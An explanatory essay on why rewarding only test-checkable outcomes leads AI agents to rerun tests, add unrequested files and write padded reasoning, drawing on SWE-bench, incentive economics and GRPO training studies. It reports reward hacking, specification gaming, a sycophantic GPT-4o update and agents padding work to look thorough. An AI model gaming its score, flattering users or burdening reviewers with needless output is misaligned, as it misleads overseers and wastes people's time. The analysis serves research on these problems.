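# How rewarding only measurable quality leads AI agents to excess checking, documentation and other side effects

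## What agents are graded on, and when extra work is excess

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Most current agents run on a language model. Developers train and compare agents largely on results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a final answer matches the known one. These results are easy to score by the thousand, but they leave out a lot, including the time the agent took, the money it spent, the effort needed to read its work, and whether its checks and documents were useful. This could lead agents to neglect some of these things and overproduce others. For example, a coding agent might keep testing a finished fix or write a report that nobody requested.

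People tend to conflate three questions: whether agents do more than a task needs, whether the extra work is useless, and whether the reward (the number that training pushes a model to increase) caused it. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. Extra work can turn out to be useful, and useless work can have other causes, such as a line in the agent's instructions or habits in the human writing the model learned from.

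### One bug fix, from report to score

The function `kernS` in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, once crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The bug report is now a task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good task. A hypothetical agent fixes the crash by changing a few lines. It then writes four new test files, runs them ten times and adds a two-page summary document to the repository (the project's store of code). Its submission would pass under the benchmark's actual grading.

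Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, built the original collection of 2,294 tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Each task comes from a change that a project's maintainers accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that altered the project's tests. It includes the text of the issue, a snapshot of the repository from before the fix, and the task tests, which decide whether an agent's code counts as a solution. Some task tests fail on the snapshot and must pass after the fix (fail-to-pass). The rest already pass and must keep passing (pass-to-pass), to guard against breaking something else. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. For `kernS`, the fail-to-pass test checks that the function returns `2*x/(x-1)` for the input that used to crash it.

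The agent gets the issue and the snapshot, but not the tests. After it submits its patch (the full set of its changes), a grading script takes a clean copy of the snapshot, adds the official tests, applies the patch and runs the test files that the original human change touched. The patch succeeds if every listed test passes and fails otherwise, so a partial fix counts the same as a patch that breaks something else (*Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, 2026).

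So only the few changed lines directly affect the score. The patch includes the four test files, but the script would not run them. Brand and Denain note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that it runs only the files of the official test patch. The patch contains no record of the ten reruns, and no test opens the summary, which is a text file. The extra work could still have changed the result indirectly if a rerun had exposed a fault and the agent had fixed it, but none of the reruns exposed one.

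The benchmark is now less trusted. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, and every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some fixes or task details from memory. In 18.8% of the audited tasks (about 26), the tests check for functionality that the task description never mentions. For example, one SymPy task describes a missing root of an equation, but its tests also cover two other issues that the same human change had fixed. An agent can pass that task only by doing more than the description asks. The grading therefore favours extra work on some tasks, and the agent cannot tell from the description which ones.

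### How a score changes behaviour

Training is the direct route. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop: the model gets a prompt and writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. For an agent, the thing that gets a rating is a trajectory, the full record of its steps on one task. Suppose that the rating is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result:

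R(trajectory) = 1 if every task test passes, and 0 otherwise.

The trajectory with ten reruns and one with the same fix and a single run both earn 1, so the reward doesn't train the agent to drop the other nine. Training would encourage more checking only if there were a further incentive, such as a slightly higher chance of passing with no penalty for the extra runs.

A benchmark can also change what agents do without being used in training, because developers adjust their agents in response to the scores. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported a score of 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified. In a methodology note, it disclosed that it had prompted the model to use tools "ideally more than 100 times" and to write its own tests before attempting the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* prints the prompt behind that model's best result on the same benchmark,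 which has even stronger instructions to test. The model must test its code rigorously and "do it many times", write additional tests after the existing ones pass, and remember that hidden tests must pass too. It is unclear how much these instructions helped. Anthropic gives no score without them, and OpenAI attributes the gain of close to 20% that it reports to three other reminders, about persistence, tool use and planning.

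If the `kernS` agent had worked under either prompt, it would have been following instructions when it wrote four test files and did ten reruns, so an observer could learn nothing about its training from that work.

Scores also affect which agent designs developers choose. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argued that a narrow focus on accuracy had made the leading agents needlessly complex and costly, since a developer could top a leaderboard just by spending more on each task.

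### Proxies, and two ways for them to fail

Passing the task tests is a measurable proxy for what people want, which is a sound fix that the project can accept. Under the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law comes from Charles Goodhart's observation about British monetary policy in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control.

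OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, using an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Before launch, the company's offline evaluations, which it calls a proxy for usefulness, had generally looked good, as had a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI says that several changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, and that the user ratings likely amplified the shift.

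Reward hacking is when a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for much the same thing and collects around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track, so it went in circles hitting the same ones.

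The `kernS` agent's fix works, so it has not done this. Its surplus files are side effects, meaning changes in behaviour or in the world that the evaluation signal neither requires nor measures. An evaluation signal is any score by which people judge an agent's work, in training or afterwards. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced negative side effects as a research problem in AI safety, making them one of its five topics. Its example was a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

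A narrow measure may omit something people value, such as readable code, and the agent then neglects it because it has no incentive to supply it. The measure may also omit a burden on people, such as the time a reviewer spends. The agent then has no incentive to hold back, so it produces too much. The boat differs from both cases because each green block earned it a reward. The `kernS` agent gets no reward per test file, but this kind of overproduction requires only that extra files carry no penalty.

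One patch can show both neglect and overproduction. Suppose the `kernS` fix duplicates code that already exists elsewhere in SymPy and leaves a comment above the function that is now false. The agent has then run its own four files ten times but missed two problems that a maintainer might well raise first, and maintainers do turn down patches that pass the tests. Even its testing may have been inadequate. Brand and Denain point to work by Wang and colleagues, who found that some model-written patches cause failures in a project's full test suite, most of which the benchmark never runs. Running four new files ten times could easily miss a failure that one run of the full suite would show.

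### When one more check is worth its cost

Whether a check is excess depends on what one could expect of it beforehand, set against its cost. Let p be the probability that the fix still contains a fault, d the probability that the check would reveal the fault if there is one, L the loss that people avoid by catching it now, and c the cost of the check in computing, waiting and attention. The check is worth running if

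p × d × L > c

and it is excess checking if the left side is smaller. A pass-or-fail score in effect sets c to zero, and then any check with the slightest chance of catching something looks worthwhile.

Some made-up figures show how a test can stop being worth its cost after one run. Suppose the `kernS` fix has a 20% chance of a fault, a test would reveal that fault 80% of the time, and a missed fault costs 100 dollars of somebody's time. The first run has an expected benefit of 16 dollars and costs perhaps ten cents. If it passes, the chance of a remaining fault drops to just under 5%, and any remaining fault is one this test does not detect. A second run on the same code therefore has a chance of detection, d, of about zero and isn't worth even ten cents. A different test with a 30% chance of exposing the remaining fault would still be worth about 1.40 dollars.

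An edit can introduce a new fault, which gives the agent a reason to run the tests again. Ten test runs may all be justified if each follows an edit, but ten in a row on unchanged code can hardly be, unless the tests are flaky, meaning that they pass on one run and fail on the next. Many sensible checks find nothing, so a clean result doesn't show that a check was excessive. Even a confirmatory recheck, a repeated check that finds no error and changes nothing, may have been reasonable when the agent made it.

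The same comparison applies to documents, except that most of the time spent is the readers'. If three reviewers each spend four minutes on the `kernS` summary, and it has a one-in-ten chance of saving a later developer half an hour, the summary is excess because it uses twelve minutes to save an expected three. Two pages on the redesign of a payment system could be justified because they might save days.

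Quantity alone can't show whether extra work is excess, although four test files do look like a lot. Brand and Denain counted an average of only five changed lines in the human fixes for benchmark tasks that annotators estimated would take under 15 minutes. But the human changes in SWE-bench all included changes to tests, because Jimenez and colleagues selected for that, so some testing beyond the fix is normal practice. More work can also improve results. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system that writes programs, whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 77.2% to 82.0% on SWE-bench Verified when Anthropic sampled several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke visible tests and used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

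Kapoor and colleagues also found extra work that did not significantly improve accuracy. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they compared published agents that debug, explore alternatives or reflect on their errors with a simple baseline that retried the model with slightly more randomness each time. The best published agent was not significantly more accurate than the baseline, and one agent, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. This is much better evidence of excess than a count of steps, because it compares costs at roughly the same accuracy. But the problems were easy, and the researchers acknowledge that debugging and reflection may help on harder ones. The figures for such comparisons are not hard to collect. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists delay, tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), dollars per task, tool calls and retries. These figures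 measure the resources an agent uses, but not how useful its checks were.

### What different evidence can settle

A theorist can prove, under assumptions about what an agent can do and how its actions are penalised, that an agent maximising a pass-or-fail reward has no reason to leave out the four test files. Only observation can show whether any real agent behaves this way. An analyst can delete the files from the finished patch and rerun the task tests to establish that the pass did not depend on them. That makes them unneeded edits, meaning parts of a patch that can be removed without failing the task tests. They may still be useful, since one of them might catch a fault two years later. Judging usefulness requires asking the people who maintain the code, who will read only a limited number of patches and will not always agree.

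None of this shows what causes the extra work. To find out, researchers need to train copies of one model with rewards that differ in only one respect, such as whether they penalize checks, and then count the checks each copy runs. An experiment that varies only the prompt can show the prompt's effect but not the reward's.

Reports from people using the systems are the least rigorous of these kinds of evidence. A developer who complains about a repository full of summaries does not record how many patches came without one, and satisfied users write fewer complaints. But such reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. In the GPT-4o episode, some testers felt that something was off but had no figures to counter the good evaluations and the favourable user trial. OpenAI later concluded that it should have given their concerns more weight.

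## What formal models predict

Long before anyone trained an AI agent, economists had worked out what happens when pay depends on only part of a job. They study the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it but cannot observe everything the agent does. The two are usually an employer and a worker. A developer who chooses a reward has a similar relationship with the AI system trained on it, and several papers have applied the economics to AI.

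### Paying for the measurable part of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage when the theory of the time implied stronger incentives. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so paying for one also draws attention away from the others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend more time on the basic skills that standardised tests cover and less on students' curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing.

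In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task. The efforts together produce a benefit B for the employer and a personal cost C for the worker, and the wage rises by an amount α for each unit of measured performance. Suppose there are two tasks, and the employer can measure the first perfectly and the second not at all. The best rate of pay for the first task is then

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

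B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ describes how quickly extra effort on the second task becomes more burdensome, and C₁₂ how much effort on the first task adds to that burden. (The general formula also lowers the rate if measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.)

Suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is 0 and the best pay rate for the first task is its full value, 1. If the tasks compete for the worker's energy and C₁₂ is 0.5, the best rate drops to 0.5, because the employer cannot pay for the second task and can only encourage it by paying less for the first. If work on the first task makes the second easier and C₁₂ is −0.5, the best rate rises to 1.5.

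Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a home renovation in which the owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasurable work and that an hour of work takes the contractor the same effort whichever task it is spent on. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would then lead the contractor to work only on finishing on time. The owner does best to pay a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

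This works only because the contractor is willing to work some hours without a bonus and to divide them as the owner asks. An AI agent has no wage and no working hours it enjoys. The nearest equivalent would be the habits a language model picks up from human writing and earlier training, which may lead it to write readable code even when nobody scores readability. If an agent had no such habits, weakening the reward for passing tests would only make it pass fewer tests.

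### Rewards that leave something out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards to contracts, which almost never cover every circumstance. Rewards are incomplete because designers overlook some circumstances, decide that specifying them isn't worth the effort, or want something that no known technique can turn into a reward. The paper therefore treats a flawed reward as the normal case and applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to it. For example, a designer can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but can hardly reward it for making room for other drivers. A weaker reward for speed might then produce better driving overall.

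They also explain why incomplete contracts mostly work between people. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore a vase in its path, but a human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because courts, reputation and a sense of shame fill in what the contract omits. A human contractor who fixed `kernS` would probably know not to leave four scratch test files in somebody else's repository, even though no test forbids it. An agent has to get both that knowledge and a reason to act on it from something other than the score.

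*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves two theorems about how bad the results can get when an AI system's objective omits things a person values. In its model, the world has L attributes, the person wants more of each, and the system is given a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

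According to the first theorem, if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has reached its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the system would not yet have settled on a final state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of those and nothing for the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first,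 levels off and then drops below its starting point, whichever two attributes the system maximises.

The second theorem concerns much worse outcomes. For any level of utility, however low, fully optimising any incomplete proxy ends at or below that level if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when the feasible states above each level of utility form a closed and bounded set, which loosely means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every attribute, with some further conditions, guarantee this.

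A bug fix probably doesn't meet the conditions for disaster. A bloated patch can do only limited harm to a reviewer, who can close it. Both theorems also assume that the proxy keeps rising as its attributes improve, but a pass-or-fail score can't rise above 1. Once a patch is certain to pass, the agent gains nothing by making the code less readable. The argument in the first proof still applies as long as neglecting an omitted quality would improve the chance of passing.

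### From 50–50 to 90–10

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn Holmstrom and Milgrom's result into a formula for AI agents. They start from four axioms that they think no alignment researcher could deny:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
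- The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.

A further assumption does much of the work, and it's easier to deny. The agent has to behave as if it maximised a weighted sum of all the qualities, with these effective weights:

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much people value a quality and r is how much the evaluation rewards it. The alignment gap λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than people's actual aims, drives the agent's behaviour. A quality's distortion index is its effective weight divided by w. The index is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality, which is the lowest value any quality can have.

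Their main proposition is that the agent gives each unmeasured quality no more effort than the best allocation does, and strictly less if both allocations give every quality some effort. Under the best allocation, the last bit of effort is worth the same on every quality, since otherwise moving some effort would help. The same is true of the agent's allocation when worth is calculated with the effective weights. Suppose the agent gave an unmeasured quality more effort than the best allocation does. Because of diminishing returns, the last bit of effort there would be worth less than under the best allocation. To equalize returns, the agent would also have to give every other quality more effort than the best allocation does, which would exceed the budget.

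Suppose that an agent has one unit of effort to divide between correctness, which the tests measure, and readability, which they don't. People value the two equally (w = 1), and each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it. The best split is 50 to 50, with a total value of 1.41. If the alignment gap is 0.5 and the reward weight on correctness is 2, the effective weights are 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 for correctness and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for readability. Because quality is the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, 2.25 to 0.25, or 90 to 10. Correctness improves by about a third, readability falls by more than half, and the total value drops to 1.26.

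Other reward weights give other splits:

| Reward weight on correctness | Effort on correctness and readability | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 to 50 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 69 to 31 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 80 to 20 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 90 to 10 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 96 to 4 | 1.18 |

The table reproduces Holmstrom and Milgrom's conclusion that weaker incentives can be better. The top row, which Wang and Huang's axioms exclude, corresponds to the fixed wage. Developers should not take that row literally, because the model holds the agent's ability constant. Without any reward for correct code, the agent might never have learned to fix bugs.

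The row for 0.5 shows that one of Wang and Huang's corollaries is wrong. They state that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true value. In this row, correctness has a reward weight of half its true value, yet it gets 69% of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. This happens because the budget is fixed and there are only two qualities, so any effort readability loses goes to correctness. To tell whether a quality gets too little effort, one has to compare its index with those of the other qualities, not just check whether it is below 1.

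### Do more tools make it worse?

Wang and Huang also claim that the problem grows without bound as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one quality dimension (whether the agent uses it correctly), and some pairs of tools add another (whether the agent properly passes one tool's output to the other). With T tools there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is now the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. A team that can evaluate only two dimensions per tool would cover 36% of them with 10 tools and 4% with 100.

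The arithmetic is right if the fraction of interacting pairs stays constant, but that fraction might fall as tools are added. If each new tool interacts with only a few existing ones, the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and an evaluation team could keep up.

Lower coverage doesn't always mean a bigger loss. Wang and Huang treat this pattern as following from their main proposition, but the proposition shows only that there is some loss. With many equally valued qualities, an alignment gap of 0.5 and a reward weight of 2, the agent loses 11% of the achievable value when the evaluation covers half the qualities and 13% when it covers a quarter. It loses only 2% when the evaluation covers one in a hundred, because so few measured qualities can't draw much effort away from the rest. The loss does keep growing if the developer concentrates the reward as coverage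 shrinks. If the reward weight rises from 2 at half coverage to 10 at a tenth, the loss reaches about 45%. This case may be closer to a coding agent whose whole reward depends on one set of tests, but the rising reward weight is an additional assumption.

A single overall score for an agent's trajectory could cover every dimension of quality. Whether it distorts the agent's behaviour depends on whether each quality affects the score, and by how much. Wang and Huang argue that a single score carries only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. This can't be right in general, because their own measure of what people want is also a single number, and an agent that maximised it would have no distortion.

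### Why an agent might do too much

All of these results predict too little of whatever the reward omits. In Wang and Huang's model, total effort is fixed and more of any quality is always good. If documentation is an unmeasured quality, the model implies that agents write too little of it, but the `kernS` agent wrote too much in its two-page summary. Wang and Huang do give padding as an example, in which agents write too much because evaluators favour long answers. But because their model treats more of every quality as good, it can't represent something that people want less of.

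Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a closer case, in which an auto repair shop pays its mechanics for each completed repair and they start to mislead customers about which repairs they need. The mechanics earn money directly from the extra work. Agents rarely earn reward per check or per page, so something else must explain their overproduction. There are at least three possible explanations.

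One is that checks can raise the measured score while nobody charges the agent for them. Suppose a successful fix is worth 10 dollars and each check costs 0.40 dollars in computing and waiting. After v checks, the probability of success is

0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5^v

so it starts at 50% and approaches 90%, with each check closing half of the remaining distance.

| Checks | Probability of success | Expected value ($) | Cost of checks ($) | Net value ($) |
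|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 7.00 | 0.40 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 8.00 | 0.80 | 7.20 |
| 3 | 85.0% | 8.50 | 1.20 | 7.30 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 8.75 | 1.60 | 7.15 |
| 10 | 90.0% | 9.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

Three checks give the highest net value. The third adds 0.50 dollars of expected value and the fourth only 0.25, which is less than it costs. But an agent whose reward depends only on success gains from every check, so if its limit is ten, it runs all ten. The last seven checks cost 2.80 dollars and add about 0.50, so the net value falls to 5.00 dollars, the same as with no checks.

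Each of those seven checks makes success slightly more likely. They are excessive because of the resources they use, which the agent's reward doesn't count. That omission can explain why an agent writes a fourth kind of test, but it gives the agent no positive reason to rerun an identical test ten times.

Another possible explanation is that documents look like quality to graders. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for workers who put effort into changing the measure itself, for example by manipulating accounting figures. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) uses a model in which this can happen without deception. The model extends work by Kleinberg and Raghavan on when people who face an automated classifier make real improvements and when they game it. The reward depends on coarse features of an output, and several kinds of content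 can raise the same feature. Suppose a grader scores apparent thoroughness, and a unit of effort raises the score by 1 if it goes into testing and by 2 if it goes into writing a summary. An agent that maximises the score will write the summary.

A careful grader would give the summary less weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the economist Michael Spence's model of education as a signal to employers. In that model, a qualification separates able applicants from less able ones only if it is sufficiently harder for the less able to get. A language model can write two confident pages on a broken fix about as easily as on a sound one, so the pages are weak evidence that the fix works. Graders may still reward the pages if they learned from human work, where a long write-up was more often a sign of care.

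Graders may also lack the time to look further. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI output becomes cheap, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource. They expect firms to use more output that satisfies measurable proxies but misses what people intended. Their broad economic model doesn't cover documentation specifically, but it suggests why a grader might rely on appearances. This explanation applies only where a human or a model reads the work, not where tests alone decide the score.

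The remaining candidate is that training may credit every step of a successful run, including steps that contributed nothing. If the `kernS` agent passes after ten reruns, an update could make both the fix and the reruns more likely. The models above leave out this effect of learning because they describe an agent that has already found its best behaviour.

These explanations predict different patterns. If agents check too much because checks aren't penalized, extra checking should be most common where another check could still raise the chance of passing, and should shrink when checks are penalized. If graders mistake documentation for quality, agents trained with graders who read it should write more than agents trained only on tests. Only indiscriminate credit would actively encourage steps that neither improve the result nor impress anyone.

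### What happens when the assumptions change

The prediction of neglect depends on a fixed budget of effort. An agent often has some choice about how long to run, and then it can work more on correctness without working less on readability. If the agent in the 90-to-10 example has five units of effort instead of one, it puts 4.5 into correctness and 0.5 into readability, the same amount readability got under the original best split.

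The problem is now excess effort. Suppose each unit of effort subtracts 0.71 from the value people receive, the deduction at which one unit in total would have been the right amount. The best allocation of one unit had a net value of about 0.71. The five-unit run produces twice as much value with five times the effort, so its net value is about −0.71. The same reward therefore leads to neglect when the limit on effort is tight and to overproduction when it is loose. Real agents face limits on time, steps and text, so both could occur, and the balance should vary from task to task.

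The models also assume that the agent behaves as if it maximised the score, but training may not produce such an agent. In the example with ten checks, the fourth check raises the chance of success by 2.5 percentage points. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 1,500 runs with three checks and another 1,500 with four. The tenth check adds only 0.04 points, which would take nearly five million runs of each kind to detect. Training updates can accumulate small differences without a formal test, but noise could easily hide one that small. So it's reasonable to expect an agent to run more than three checks when the score doesn't penalise them, but less reasonable to expect exactly ten.

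Incomplete optimisation may help when an objective omits some qualities. In the recommender example, utility rose before it fell, so a system that stopped early would have done some good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting optimisation to reduce the risk from a flawed objective. The theorems don't show whether current coding agents have passed the point where utility starts to fall.

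Wang and Huang answer doubts about maximisation by saying that the agent only has to behave as if it were maximising. They propose estimating the alignment gap by comparing what an agent does with and without evaluation. That could miss the most relevant case, in which an agent that learned in training to run ten checks may run ten whether or not anyone is scoring it. The comparison would then show no gap, even though the reward had produced the habit. Wang and Huang report no experiments and leave such tests to future work.

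The results depend most on the assumption that effort on one quality does nothing for another. Writing a test can force an agent to work out what a function is supposed to do, which may lead to clearer code. If each unit of effort on correctness also counts as a quarter of a unit on readability, and the weights stay the same, the agent now puts all its effort into correctness. Yet readability rises from 0.32 in the original example to 0.50, and the loss relative to the best allocation shrinks from 11% to 2%. If the spillover is half a unit, the loss disappears, because people would also want all the effort to go into correctness. Wang and Huang accept that such links weaken their result, but point out that some neglect persists as long as an unmeasured quality isn't perfectly tied to the measured ones.

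Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the choice of incentives depends on whether work on one task makes the other easier for the worker. It does not depend in the same way on whether the results are worth more together. Readable code may be more valuable when it is also correct, but that gives an agent no reason to make it readable if its score ignores readability. If writing tests makes a clean design easier to produce, though, a stronger reward for passing tests could improve both, depending on the kind of work it encourages. Tests that probe how SymPy handles fractions could help an agent simplify `kernS`, but identical reruns would not.

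## Reasoning models rewarded for correct answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers often train these models on maths problems and reward them for little besides a correct final answer, so they are a real case to compare with the idealised agents of economic theory. They are also simpler than coding agents, because most of the models in the studies below use no tools and a recheck is only a passage where the model reviews what it has already written.

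*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards only for accuracy and for keeping to a set format. The model's answers grew longer and its performance improved as training went on. DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when the model started to reconsider what it had written. These observations don't by themselves show that the reward taught the model to check its work, or that the checking made it better.

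### From four answers to one update

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Suppose there are four.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. If two are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward (0.5) from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (also 0.5). This gives the advantages, which are +1, +1, −1 and −1.
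4. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.
5. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far one update can go.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, give the general formula for right-or-wrong rewards. If k answers out of G are correct, the advantages are

correct answer: +√((G − k) / k)

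wrong answer: −√(k / (G − k))

If one of four answers is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are correct, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that always gets an easy question right therefore gets no training signal from it to recheck less.

Now suppose one of the two correct answers contains 2 rechecks and the other contains 40. Both have an advantage of +1, because the calculation uses only the final answers. The update makes all 40 rechecks more likely, including any that merely confirmed correct arithmetic.

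This indiscriminate credit might explain why agents repeat useless steps, but the wrong answers counteract it. If they also contain 2 and 40 rechecks, their negative advantages cancel the positive ones. In a single group, however, both wrong answers might happen to contain only 2 rechecks, and the update would then encourage rechecking even if it had nothing to do with success. Over many groups such accidents should average out, so that only rechecks that improve the chance of a correct answer are steadily reinforced. But useless rechecks aren't steadily discouraged either, so a model that already had the habit could easily keep it.

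### A separate bias from the length of answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) that answers might also get longer because of how GRPO calculates its updates. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. This makes long and short answers count equally, but each token in a long answer gets a smaller update.

In this made-up example, the basic working takes 1,000 tokens and each recheck adds 100:

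| Answer | Rechecks | Tokens | Advantage | Push per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1,200 | +1 | +0.83 |
| Correct | 40 | 5,000 | +1 | +0.20 |
| Wrong | 2 | 1,200 | −1 | −0.83 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5,000 | −1 | −0.20 |

Once the model has reached an answer that further rechecks won't change, it can either stop or go on. Stopping gets the stronger encouragement if the answer is right, and going on gets the weaker penalty if it is wrong. Training should therefore favour short correct answers and long wrong ones, as long as the model's internal state contains some information about whether the answer is right. The bias can't explain why a model keeps confirming a right answer, since it discourages that.

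To test the idea, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They compared GRPO with their modified version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. Answers got longer under both while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the improvement had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and gave much shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks. Both runs used the same reward, so the difference came from the update formula, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the two divisions.

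The bias probably isn't the main reason that R1-Zero writes so much. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the length of answers to 500 maths questions by R1-Zero and by the model that DeepSeek trained to make it. Correct answers averaged 621 characters before training and 4,965 after, and wrong ones 1,039 and 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, although the bias should have limited the growth of correct answers. The increase seems too large to be explained by R1-Zero solving harder questions, which need longer answers.

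Later work has found the remedies imperfect. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes the updates noisier. Another common fix is to average over all the tokens in a group, but Huang and colleagues show that this gives more weight to either the correct or the wrong answers, whichever are longer. If two wrong answers average 5,000 tokens and two correct ones 1,200, about 80% of the weight goes to the wrong ones. They propose averaging over the tokens of correct and wrong answers separately, then combining the results. In tests with two models and two training sets, their method had the highest accuracy at the end of training in three of the four cases, but the highest peak accuracy in only two.

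Researchers also disagree about how much the bias matters. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) consider its effect in GRPO "not very significant", because correct and wrong answers roughly balance each other. They found a much stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO. When they trained the same model and changed only the update formula, its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. With GSPO, answers also shrank when the training questions were about charts, diagrams and tables, but grew when the researchers added harder maths problems. A change in length is therefore poor evidence about what the reward encourages.

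### How often rechecks find an error

Length is also only a rough guide to checking, because a long answer may contain new ideas. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counted rechecks directly in the written reasoning of four models on four sets of maths problems, ranging from MATH500, which is fairly easy, to two years of AIME, a difficult American competition.

They split the text into steps at line breaks and had OpenAI's GPT-5 label each step. It marked a step as reflective only if the step explicitly monitored, evaluated or revised the model's own reasoning, as in "let me reconsider". Using the surrounding text, it divided reflective steps into rethinks, which change the approach to the problem, and rechecks, which go back over an existing result. It then classified each recheck as corrective or confirmatory. A recheck counted as corrective only if it exposed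 a real mistake and replaced it with a correct result.

Reflective steps often made up about a third or more of all steps. In Qwen3-8B, one of the four models, 40–58% of reflective steps were rechecks. About 85–95% of rechecks confirmed the earlier result, on both easy and hard problems.

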